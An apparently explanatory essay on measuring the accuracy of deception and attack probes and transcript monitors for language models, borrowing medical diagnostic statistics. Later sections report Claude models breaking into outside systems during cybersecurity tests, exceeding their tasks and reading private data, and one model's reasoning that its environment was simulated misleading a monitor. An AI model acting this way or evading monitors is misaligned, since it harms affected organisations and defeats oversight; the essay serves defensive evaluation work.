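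This criterion is useful for probes, but a developer has to apply it to negative results as well as flags. Suppose a probe flags 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones in chats, but only 45% and 2.5% in coding sessions. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 18 in both settings, so at the same base rate a flag is equally likely to be right. But the likelihood ratio of a negative result rises from 0.11 in chats to 0.56 in coding sessions, because the probe misses 55% of real cases there instead of 10%. A developer who checked only how often flags were right would not notice this change.

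The choice of word matters less than how people use the number. A sensitivity can be correct for the test set, but it is a mistake to expect the same sensitivity in traffic with a different mix of cases.

### A weighted average

Overall sensitivity is an average over kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, warns doctors that studies tend to report such averages for broad populations, which may be wrong for the kind of patient in front of them. Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied a dipstick test for urinary infections. The test detected 92% of infections among patients with many typical symptoms, whom doctors already thought likely to be infected, but only 56% (a very imprecise estimate) among patients they thought less likely to be infected.

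In an invented example, a probe catches 95% of obvious cases and 40% of subtle ones. It wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless conversations and 21% of look-alikes, which are harmless conversations that resemble real cases. The developer's test set contains mostly obvious cases and few look-alikes, but deployment has more subtle cases and more look-alikes.

| Kind of conversation | Share flagged | Share of test set | Share in deployment |
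|---|---|---|---|
| Real, obvious | 95% | 70% of real cases | 20% of real cases |
| Real, subtle | 40% | 30% of real cases | 80% of real cases |
| **All real cases** | | **78.5% flagged** | **51% flagged** |
| Harmless, ordinary | 1% | 95% of harmless cases | 80% of harmless cases |
| Harmless, look-alike | 21% | 5% of harmless cases | 20% of harmless cases |
| **All harmless cases** | | **2% flagged** | **5% flagged** |

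On the test set, sensitivity is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%. In deployment it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. The change in the mix of conversations also raises the false positive rate from 2% to 5%. The probe, its threshold and its accuracy on each kind of conversation are the same as before. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would expect 0.39% of flags to be right based on the test results, but only 0.10% would be.

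Look-alikes also make up 84% of false flags in deployment but 20% of harmless traffic, so a second test applied only to flagged cases gets a harder mix than the probe did.

### The Gemini probes by type of text

Kramár and colleagues' study of cyberattack requests is unusually informative about this problem because they published error rates for each type of text separately. They also deliberately made their test sets differ from the training data. They took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and ordinary traffic for testing from another. They set thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts.

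The table compares the linear probe that averages over the whole text, the selected probe (which uses attention weighting in ten-token windows), and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt.

| Type of text | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless texts wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short look-alikes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
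| Look-alike conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests in very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

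Security experts wrote or collected the short look-alikes, such as a question about how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The look-alike conversations are synthetic and seem to lead up to an attack but never reach one. For the very long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or among several code repositories. The jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, are published methods applied automatically to the short requests. For the last row, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story, and an automatic check confirmed that the answers to the rewritten requests were still harmful.

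A developer who had tested the averaging probe only on short requests would have expected it to catch about 86% of attacks, but it caught fewer than 1% in very long texts. Scoring the text in windows instead of averaging over all of it fixed this problem, even with no long texts in the training data.

The other repair, training on long texts, also solved the problem of length but left many other failures. It cut an attention probe's misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but the retrained probe still missed 29.3% of the conversations that turned malicious and 35.5% of the disguised requests.

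It is also hard to predict which kinds of case will be difficult. The selected probe missed fewer jailbroken requests than plain ones, even though the researchers had made the jailbroken requests from the plain ones and included no jailbreaks in the training data. The probe still missed about a quarter of the malicious conversations in the test, although its training data included conversations of that kind.

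Probes aren't the only classifiers with this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash also made many more errors on some types of text than on others. Its false positive rate was more than 40 times as high on short look-alikes as on ordinary short prompts, while the selected probe's was about ten times as high. If look-alikes made up 1% of a service's harmless short prompts, the probe's overall false positive rate would be 0.76%. On a service for security professionals where they made up half, it would be 3.7%.

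Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The published percentages for look-alike conversations are all consistent with a test set of 61 conversations. If that is the size, the two probes' rates of 8.2% and 11.5% correspond to five and seven false alarms. The very long attacks are also artificial. A real attacker might spread a request over many parts of a long text, which could make it harder to detect with a probe that looks at ten tokens at a time.

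### A lie detector that fired on fiction

One researcher used true and false statements to train a probe to detect deception in Mistral 7B, a small open model, and then tested it on common language-model tasks. The probe did well when the model was explicitly asked for facts or lies. It also detected many of the model's invented answers to unanswerable questions, such as what goes into a "Grinmoss Potion", although its training data included no such answers.

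The probe also fired on harmless text. It scored as dishonest short stories the model had been asked to write and correct answers to programming and reasoning problems. It fired when the model wrote code to print "do as i say" ten times, but much less when the phrase was "hello world", a standard exercise for beginners. Replacing "dollars" with a made-up word in a simple subtraction problem also made the probe fire, as did answering "no" instead of "yes" to a question about liking dogs.

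The researcher suggested that the probe was detecting whenever the model did something other than recall a fact. A test set of facts and lies could not have distinguished this from detecting lies. Like the healthy people in the early antigen studies, the true statements in such a set differ from the target cases in more than the condition being tested for.

Adding stories labelled as honest to the training data stopped the probe from firing on fiction, but it still raised false alarms on reasoning problems. The fix worked only when the researcher fitted the probe by logistic regression, and failed with a simpler method that finds the main direction in which the paired activations differ. This evidence comes from one kind of probe, mostly on one small model, and probes for other models had noticeably different error rates.

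### From one kind of deception to another

The second failure is poor sensitivity to kinds of deception that were absent from training. In 2026, another researcher took three sets of dialogues that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used to study strategic deception: role-playing, concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on a test. The researcher ran the text through five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, trained a probe on each set and tested it on the other two.

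The probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the same set, but 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, across the 30 tests on a different set. Without five of those tests, the average was about 0.52. In those five, one per model, probes trained on role-playing and tested on deliberate underperformance had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive.

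Reversing the scores of those five probes would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84. But a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to reverse them.

The researcher points out that these results do not refute the original ones, which came from a model with 70 billion parameters. The original probe was also trained on simple factual statements, while these probes were trained on the dialogues themselves. The small models only read the dialogues, which the larger model had written. Format may account for part of the failure, since the role-playing set consists of free-form conversation and the underperformance set consists of multiple-choice answers. Within the underperformance set, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that it relied on a shortcut unrelated to deception.

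These reversed scores go beyond ordinary spectrum bias. The antigen test measured the same protein in early and advanced cancer, but early cancers produced less of it. A probe that ranks honest answers above deceptive ones is presumably measuring something else, which happened to accompany deception in its training data. A developer who knew the mix of cases in deployment could correct for ordinary spectrum bias, but not for reversed scores.

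### What developers can do about it

Developers can start by reporting error rates for each kind of case, as Kramár and colleagues did. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025) argue in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* that doctors err when they combine a probability tailored to one patient with a sensitivity averaged over everyone. A doctor might estimate the chance of a blood clot from a patient's swelling and history of cancer, then update it with the average accuracy of an ultrasound scan, even though severe clots are often easier to see. Weisenthal and Chowdhry want studies to report sensitivity and specificity for patients with given characteristics.

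Suppose a developer uses the averaging probe to screen very long prompts and knows that 1 in 1,000 of them contains an attack. Bayes' rule implies that 7.6% of the probe's flags on these prompts are correct if we use its error rates on short prompts, but only 0.17% if we use its error rates on long ones.

Separate error rates for each kind of case also let a developer recalculate the average error rate for a new mix of cases. The share of look-alikes in harmless traffic is easy to estimate from a random sample, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The mix of real cases is much harder to estimate, because someone would have to find the subtle ones first. And no one can report an error rate for a kind of case that nobody thought to test.

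Medical researchers try to avoid a selected mix of patients by enrolling every eligible patient in order of arrival, which they call consecutive sampling. Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compared 487 studies of medical tests by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. The probe in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so its odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 19, and its ratio is 171.

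Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively reported ratios about 1.5 times as high as those that did. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people reported ratios 4.9 times as high. Inflation of that size would make the probe appear to have a sensitivity of 96% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. But the 95% interval for the 4.9 runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation.

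For a probe, consecutive sampling means taking conversations as they arrive and keeping the ones that are hard to label. With a sample of 10,000, developers could measure a false positive rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 real cases would take a million labelled conversations. Even with those 100 cases, a sensitivity near 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Developers therefore have to measure sensitivity mainly on planted cases, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

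If the condition is rare, developers can reset the threshold using a few thousand unlabelled conversations from the new setting. This controls false alarms but can't restore sensitivity, and a stricter threshold will reduce sensitivity further. Retraining on examples from the new setting can reduce false alarms and improve sensitivity, though the experiments with fiction and long texts suggest that it mostly helps with the kind of text added. Developers would also need to repeat these checks, because a model, unlike most diseases, may change in response to the test.

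## Verification bias: what is lost when only flagged cases are examined further

A developer who has run a cascade for some time could try to calculate the probe's sensitivity and specificity from the records of examined conversations. Suppose analysts in the running example examine every flagged conversation and make no mistakes. They find 90 real cases and 49,995 false alarms. Because the probe flagged every conversation in these records, its sensitivity appears to be 100% and its specificity 0%. The true figures are 90% and 95%. The records leave out the ten real cases that the probe missed and the 949,905 harmless conversations that it correctly left unflagged.

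Verification bias is the error that comes from confirming the true state mainly in cases the first test flagged. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the blood test for prostate cancer as a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a cutoff, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

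Verification bias does not distort the positive predictive value, because that value concerns only flagged cases. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds the condition that the test result alone must determine which cases are followed up. If analysts pick the flags that look most alarming for other reasons, the share they confirm will be too high. A developer who meets this condition can calculate from the records that 0.18% of flags are correct, but not how many cases the probe misses.

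Using weaker evidence for the unexamined cases creates a different error. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had an angiogram, the reference standard. The researchers assumed the other 74 had no clots because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A developer who assumes that an unflagged conversation was harmless because nobody complained makes the same mistake.

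### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that requires the costly test on only some of the unflagged cases. Cronin and Vickers work through it for an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

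Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Of the 60 biopsied patients without cancer, 35 had normal scans, a specificity of 58%.

The correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients and applies it to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350 / (350 + 33), or 91%, whereas the uncorrected figures made the scan look sensitive but not very specific.

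This works only if, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. Suppose that 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans had symptoms, and that doctors biopsied 30 of these but only 10 of the other 350. If all five cancers found were among the patients with symptoms, the correction would wrongly apply their high rate to people without symptoms. A statistician who knew which patients had symptoms could correct each group separately, and would estimate about 8 cancers among the 50 patients with symptoms, none among the other 350, and a sensitivity of 89% instead of 57%.

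The statistician can do this only if the doctors recorded the symptoms. An analyst may examine an unflagged conversation because a user complained or something went wrong afterwards, and such conversations are probably more likely to have the condition. Developers should therefore record why they examined each conversation, or choose unflagged conversations at random, which makes the assumption true by design.

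Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two patients. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers found in the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 77% with two cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the women examined after a negative test had the disease. A single case among those women would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans was much more stable, because its researchers had found 32 missed cases.

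### What a clean audit can show

The correction works worst for good screening programmes, because they miss few cases. If the developer in the running example audits a random 10,000 of the 949,915 unflagged conversations and finds no real case, the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If the audit finds one case, that case represents about 95 in the whole unflagged group, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 90 / (90 + 95), or 49%. The true sensitivity is 90%, but an audit of this size cannot produce any estimate between 49% and 100%.

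A clean audit is better evidence for an upper limit on the number of missed cases. If a share p of unflagged conversations have the condition, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no case is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For smaller numbers, the exact equation is better. With ten cases, it gives 26%, the limit given earlier for ten harmless models, while the rule of three gives 30%.

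For an audit of 10,000 conversations, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 285 missed cases among the 949,915. The probe's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 24% (90 flagged out of 375 real cases). If each causal analysis took eight hours, the audit would occupy about 40 people for a year.

To show that sensitivity is at least 80%, the developer would have to examine roughly 127,000 unflagged conversations without finding a case. But a sample that large would probably include at least one of the ten cases the probe missed, and the developer would then have to examine even more conversations.

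These limits assume that the audit test detects every real case. If its sensitivity is s, it detects a case in only a fraction p × s of conversations, and the limit rises to 3/(n × s).

| Sensitivity of the audit test | Missed cases that a clean audit allows | Lowest sensitivity of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 285 | 24% |
| 80% | 356 | 20% |
| 50% | 570 | 14% |
| 10% | 2,850 | 3% |

The relevant s is the audit test's sensitivity to cases the probe missed. An audit test with 80% sensitivity overall might catch only 10% of those, for example if it relies on the same representation of deception as the probe. The test must also raise almost no false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of harmless conversations, the audit would produce about 100 false cases, compared with an average of 0.1 real ones.

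### Sampling where misses are likely

A developer can find more missed cases with the same effort by sampling heavily just below the threshold. Suppose eight of the ten missed cases are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. An audit that takes 8,000 conversations from this group and 2,000 from the rest would find 1.3 missed cases on average, compared with 0.1 for a simple random audit. Each case found in the top group would count as 6.25 cases, because the audit examined 8,000 of the group's 50,000 conversations.

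The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee about the lower-scoring conversations. If the 2,000 sampled from that group contain no case, the upper limit from the rule of three is 1,350 missed cases among all 899,915, nearly five times the limit from the simple audit. Concentrating the audit near the threshold helps in deciding whether to lower the threshold, but it can't rule out a kind of case that the probe scores very low, such as short attacks hidden in long texts if the probe averages its scores.

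*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) takes this approach further when choosing the threshold of a language-model cascade. When positive cases are rare, a uniform sample contains few or none, so the method first estimates which score ranges are dense in positives. It then samples only from records above a cutoff chosen to include those ranges. This is efficient if nearly all the positives score above the cutoff, but a developer worried about hidden deception doesn't know whether they do.

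One improvement is to sort the unflagged cases with a different classifier from the one under test. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, did this with about 1.7 million online comments, testing a simple keyword filter. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate how many it missed, they used a separate language model to score the unflagged comments and sorted them by score into groups of equal size. They checked a few comments from each group, then sampled most from the groups where the labels varied most.

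The best version of this design needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor sorting classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still label a random sample from every group. Of the comments that the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic, but only about 1 in 95,000 unflagged conversations in the running example has the condition. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the share of missed cases to within 20%. Matching that precision in the running example would require examining most of the unflagged conversations, and even half that work would be impractical.

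### Using a second detector

The developer can also examine conversations flagged by an unrelated test, such as a language model that reads the text. Suppose analysts confirm 40 cases among the language model's flags, and the probe had flagged 36 of them. The probe's estimated sensitivity is then 36/40, or 90%, and the analysts have found four of the ten cases the probe missed.

This estimate is right on average only if the cases the language model catches are no easier for the probe to detect than the cases the language model misses. If both tests mainly find obvious cases, the estimate is too high. In the worst case, the ten conversations the probe missed also leave no sign in the text, so the language model misses them too. The probe would then have flagged all 40 confirmed cases, and its sensitivity would again appear to be 100%.

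*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes correction to a prostate cancer study in which three screening tests together determined who got the reference standard. With several tests, the statistician can estimate a separate rate for each combination of results. For language models, the largest group would be the conversations that no test flagged. The developer still needs to examine a random sample of those.

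### Known positives

The developer can run planted cases through the cascade instead of searching for missed ones. If the probe flags 90 of 100 planted cases, its sensitivity to cases of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. This estimate is far more precise than the clean audit's range of 24% to 100%, and it requires no causal analysis because the developer already knows which cases were planted. The weakness is spectrum bias, since planted cases may be easier to detect than real ones.

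Real incidents make more realistic test cases, but there are few of them. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through monitors that read transcripts. An offline monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. In the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, the same monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed that incident.

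The replay also showed why the monitor missed the attack. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as allowed. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions. In the third incident, the monitor probably raised an alarm only because the model itself had identified and described the harm. Three incidents are too few to estimate the monitor's sensitivity, though one known positive was enough to reveal a serious weakness.

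### Anthropic's transcript scans

Anthropic's search for these incidents had a more basic gap than any monitor's error rate. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar events, and by the next day had found three. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that the three incidents involved six of them.

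To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a separate set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its assigned target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented this. The model then broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

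Even if Anthropic had examined all 141,006 runs in the first review by hand and made no mistakes, it would have found only three incidents, because the fourth was in a transcript outside that set. The rule of three likewise bounds the number of missed cases only in the population the auditor sampled.

Anthropic only then ran the search of about 481 million transcripts described earlier. This search also covered training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which carry out parts of another agent's task. The first stage passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Both stages examined text, not activations, so the result provides no evidence of how well probes or causal analysis work.

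The wider search greatly improved coverage because it included many transcripts that nobody had reason to suspect. Coverage was still limited, as the four incidents don't include the one AISI reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

The search is much weaker evidence about misses. It found all four known incidents, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time. At the usual confidence level, it could therefore have missed up to about half of all incidents. This limit assumes that the four are typical, which is doubtful because they all came from tests built by the same outside company, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider search.

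The first stage probably misses less than the second. A model can hardly break into a system over the internet without a network or web address appearing in its transcript, so it was reasonable to clear the other 472 million at that stage. The second stage depended on Claude's judgement, and the offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead a language model that reads it. Anthropic could test the second stage by having people check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared. If they checked 10,000 and found nothing, up to about 2,800 incidents could still remain among the 9.2 million.

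Reports from victims would not have filled the gap either. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

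## Validating the reference standard without ground truth

Most of the estimates of missed cases assumed that analysts correctly judged the conversations they examined. Causal analysis can go wrong in several ways, so a developer who treats its results as correct will misjudge the probe's accuracy. Whether this makes the probe seem more or less accurate than it is depends on how often the two tests make the same mistakes.

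### What an imperfect standard does to a perfect probe

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations have the target condition, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It confirms 80 of the real cases and wrongly confirms 45 of the 900 harmless conversations. Suppose also that the probe flags exactly the 100 real cases.

| | Standard positive | Standard negative | Total |
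|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A developer who trusts the standard will conclude that the probe flagged 80 of 125 cases, a sensitivity of 64%, and correctly cleared 855 of 875 non-cases, a specificity of 97.7%. The developer will also overestimate the base rate as 12.5% instead of 10%.

The distortion is far worse when the condition is rare. If the 100 real cases were among a million conversations, the same standard would wrongly confirm 49,995 harmless ones, and the perfect probe would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.16%.

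Researchers in Thailand discarded a useful antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, because they judged it against an imperfect reference standard. The standard was culture, which means growing the bacterium from patients' samples, and the antibody test's specificity appeared to be only 73% when compared with it. Lim and colleagues later estimated that culture detects only about 62% of infections and that the antibody test's specificity is about 95%. By these estimates, many of the test's apparent false alarms were real infections that culture had missed.

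Mistakes that the probe and the standard share have the opposite effect. Take a worse probe, with the same error rates as the standard:

| Probe's mistakes | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the standard's | 80% | 53% | 95% | 93% |
| Identical to the standard's | 80% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

A developer who compared probes by their agreement with the reference standard would choose a probe that makes the same mistakes as the standard over one that makes none. Identical mistakes are an extreme case, but some overlap is likely when the probe and the standard use the same activations or were built with the same labels.

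### Correcting for known error rates

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on how to evaluate a medical test when the reference standard is missing or imperfect. The review found 51 methods for studies in which only some patients get a perfect standard, a problem called verification bias, and far fewer for studies in which the standard itself is sometimes wrong.

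The simplest of these uses the standard's known error rates to undo the damage. Let a be the number of real cases that the probe flagged. In the first table the probe flagged 100 conversations and the standard confirmed 80 of them. It should confirm 80% of the real cases and 5% of the rest, so

0.80 × a + 0.05 × (100 − a) = 80

which gives a = 100. The same reasoning applied to all 1,000 conversations, of which the standard confirmed 125, gives 100 real cases in total. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 100 out of 100, which is right.

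The correction assumes that the standard's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. For the probe with identical mistakes, the standard confirms all 125 flags, and the equation implies that the probe caught 158 of the 100 real cases. The developer can at least see that this result is impossible. But if the probe copied the standard's verdict in only one conversation in ten, the corrected sensitivity would be 88%, which is too high but looks plausible.

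The correction also requires nearly accurate error rates. If the standard's specificity were 95% but the developer assumed 97%, the perfect probe's corrected sensitivity would drop from 100% to 81%. Medical researchers can often take these rates from earlier studies that used a better standard, but causal analysis has no better standard to be checked against. The audit exercise with the chocolate recipes measured success on only one planted motive. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe one correction that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value. A developer who judges a probe against causal analysis could probably defend only bounds.

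### Combining several imperfect tests

A composite reference standard combines several tests under a rule that researchers fix in advance. A developer might run two tests on each conversation. One would ablate the model's representation of concealment and check whether the false statement disappears. The other would remove whatever gave the model a reason to lie and check whether it then tells the truth.

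The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, their mistakes are independent, and 100 of 1,000 conversations have the condition.

| A case counts as real if | Sensitivity of the composite | Specificity of the composite | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either test is positive | 96% | 90.3% | 52% |
| Both tests are positive | 64% | 99.8% | 97% |

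The same perfect probe looks mediocre under one rule and excellent under the other, so a developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could choose the one that gave the conclusion they wanted. The stricter rule mislabels 36 of the 100 real cases as harmless and counts the probe's correct flags on them as false alarms.

The composite must leave out the probe to avoid incorporation bias. An ablation test includes the probe indirectly if analysts ablate the same direction that the probe reads. They could instead ablate a direction found from separate data, or change the prompt and leave the activations alone.

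In discrepancy analysis, a third test examines only the cases where the probe and the standard disagree. This takes less work, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that researchers typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. The bias comes from cases that both tests got wrong, which nobody rechecks. The probe that copies the standard would never disagree with it, so its apparent sensitivity would stay at 100%. Even if the two tests made independent mistakes and the third test were perfect, a true sensitivity of 80% would be measured as 84%. Some researchers also send the third test a sample of the cases where the two tests agree, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think it is still unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

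### Expert panels

When no rule for combining the evidence is obvious, medical researchers sometimes let experts decide. Bladder pain syndrome, a cause of chronic pelvic pain, has no definitive test. Doctors once treated a camera examination of the bladder as the standard, but a normal result does not rule out the syndrome and the findings correlate poorly with its severity. The two questionnaires doctors commonly use don't reliably predict the disease either.

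Tirlapur, Priest and colleagues (2013), in *Bladder pain syndrome*, planned a study of two simple signs, pain as the bladder fills and tenderness when a doctor presses on it. Three national specialists would diagnose each woman from questionnaires about her symptoms and record how certain they were. The researchers would measure how well the specialists agreed. The researchers also kept the two signs out of the panel's diagnosis, again to avoid incorporation bias.

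A panel for language models could read the transcript, the records of the model's actions and the results of causal experiments, and then vote on whether the model was misleading the user. If panellists also see the probe's score, they may defer to it. Suppose the panel has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% without seeing the score, and the probe has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes. If the panel adopts the probe's result in a quarter of cases, the probe's sensitivity measured against the panel's verdicts rises from 53% to 65%, although the probe hasn't improved.

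Hiding the probe's score from the panel is easy but may not be enough, because in a cascade the panel sees only conversations the probe flagged, so panellists can guess the verdict. Mixing in unmarked, unflagged conversations would help. A panel also has no special access to what the model represents as true. If three experts all read the same persuasive but mistaken explanation of a causal experiment, they will agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

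### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis uses no reference standard. Statisticians treat the condition as latent, meaning unobserved, and every test as fallible. They then look for the base rate of the condition and the error rates of the tests that best reproduce how often each combination of test results occurs.

Two tests can give four combinations of positive and negative results. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. They can't by themselves determine the five unknowns, which are the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the base rate. For example, the four counts in the table for the perfect probe fit a perfect probe and an imperfect standard at a base rate of 10%. They fit a perfect standard and a probe with a sensitivity of 64% equally well, at a base rate of 12.5%, and many other solutions also fit.

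The missing information has to come from outside the data. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) points out that statisticians need prior estimates for at least two of the five unknowns. If the tests' mistakes may be related, there are two more unknowns, the strength of that relation among real cases and among harmless ones, and statisticians need prior estimates for at least four of the seven. Ling and colleagues studied two tests for latent tuberculosis and took their priors from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The priors strongly influence the answer, and developers have no comparable collection of studies on causal analysis to take them from.

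A third test supplies enough equations. Three tests have eight combinations of results, of which seven can vary freely, and there are seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate. If r is the base rate, and each test has a sensitivity s and a false positive rate f, the share of cases in which all three are positive is

r × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − r) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

and the other seven combinations have similar formulas.

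The reason this works is that tests with unrelated mistakes agree more often than chance only because they respond to the same condition. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 conversations have the condition, and each of three tests has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Each test flags 1,700 conversations. If the tests had nothing in common, any two would both flag about 289. They actually both flag 730, and the excess of 441 is due to the condition. As a share of all conversations, the excess for two tests is

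r × (1 − r) × (s₁ − f₁) × (s₂ − f₂)

Three tests form three pairs. Multiplying the excesses of the two pairs that include the first test, then dividing by the excess of the remaining pair, gives r × (1 − r) × (s₁ − f₁)², which doesn't depend on the other two tests. The number of conversations that all three tests flag then determines the base rate.

The same counts also fit a base rate of 90% and three tests that are usually wrong, so statisticians have to assume that the tests do better than guessing. This assumption is safe for most medical tests but less so for deception probes, some of which ranked honest answers above deceptive ones when researchers tried them on a new kind of deception.

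Hui and Walter found in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different base rates. Each population provides three free frequencies, so there are six in total to estimate six unknowns, which are the four error rates shared by both populations and a base rate for each. Lim and colleagues rework the original example, which used two skin tests for tuberculosis on 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimate that 2.8% of the school district group and 71.6% of the sanatorium group had the disease.

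### Why tests of language models strain its assumptions

All of these counts assume conditional independence, which means that among cases with the condition, one test's result gives no information about another's, and the same is true among cases without it. Two tests that read the same activations will often violate this assumption.

Suppose the three tests on the 10,000 conversations are two probes and a causal analysis, with the same error rates as before. The causal analysis makes independent mistakes, but half of each probe's false flags fall on conversations that the other probe also wrongly flags. A statistician who assumes independence will get these estimates:

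| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 16.8% |
| Sensitivity of each probe | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity of each probe | 90% | 95.7% |
| Sensitivity of the causal analysis | 80% | 51.7% |
| Specificity of the causal analysis | 90% | 90% |

The calculation counts many of the probes' joint false alarms as real cases that the causal analysis missed, so it underestimates the sensitivity of the causal analysis, even though that is the test whose errors are independent. The estimates reproduce all eight expected counts exactly, but this is not evidence that they are right, because estimating seven unknowns uses all seven free frequencies and leaves none to check the fit.

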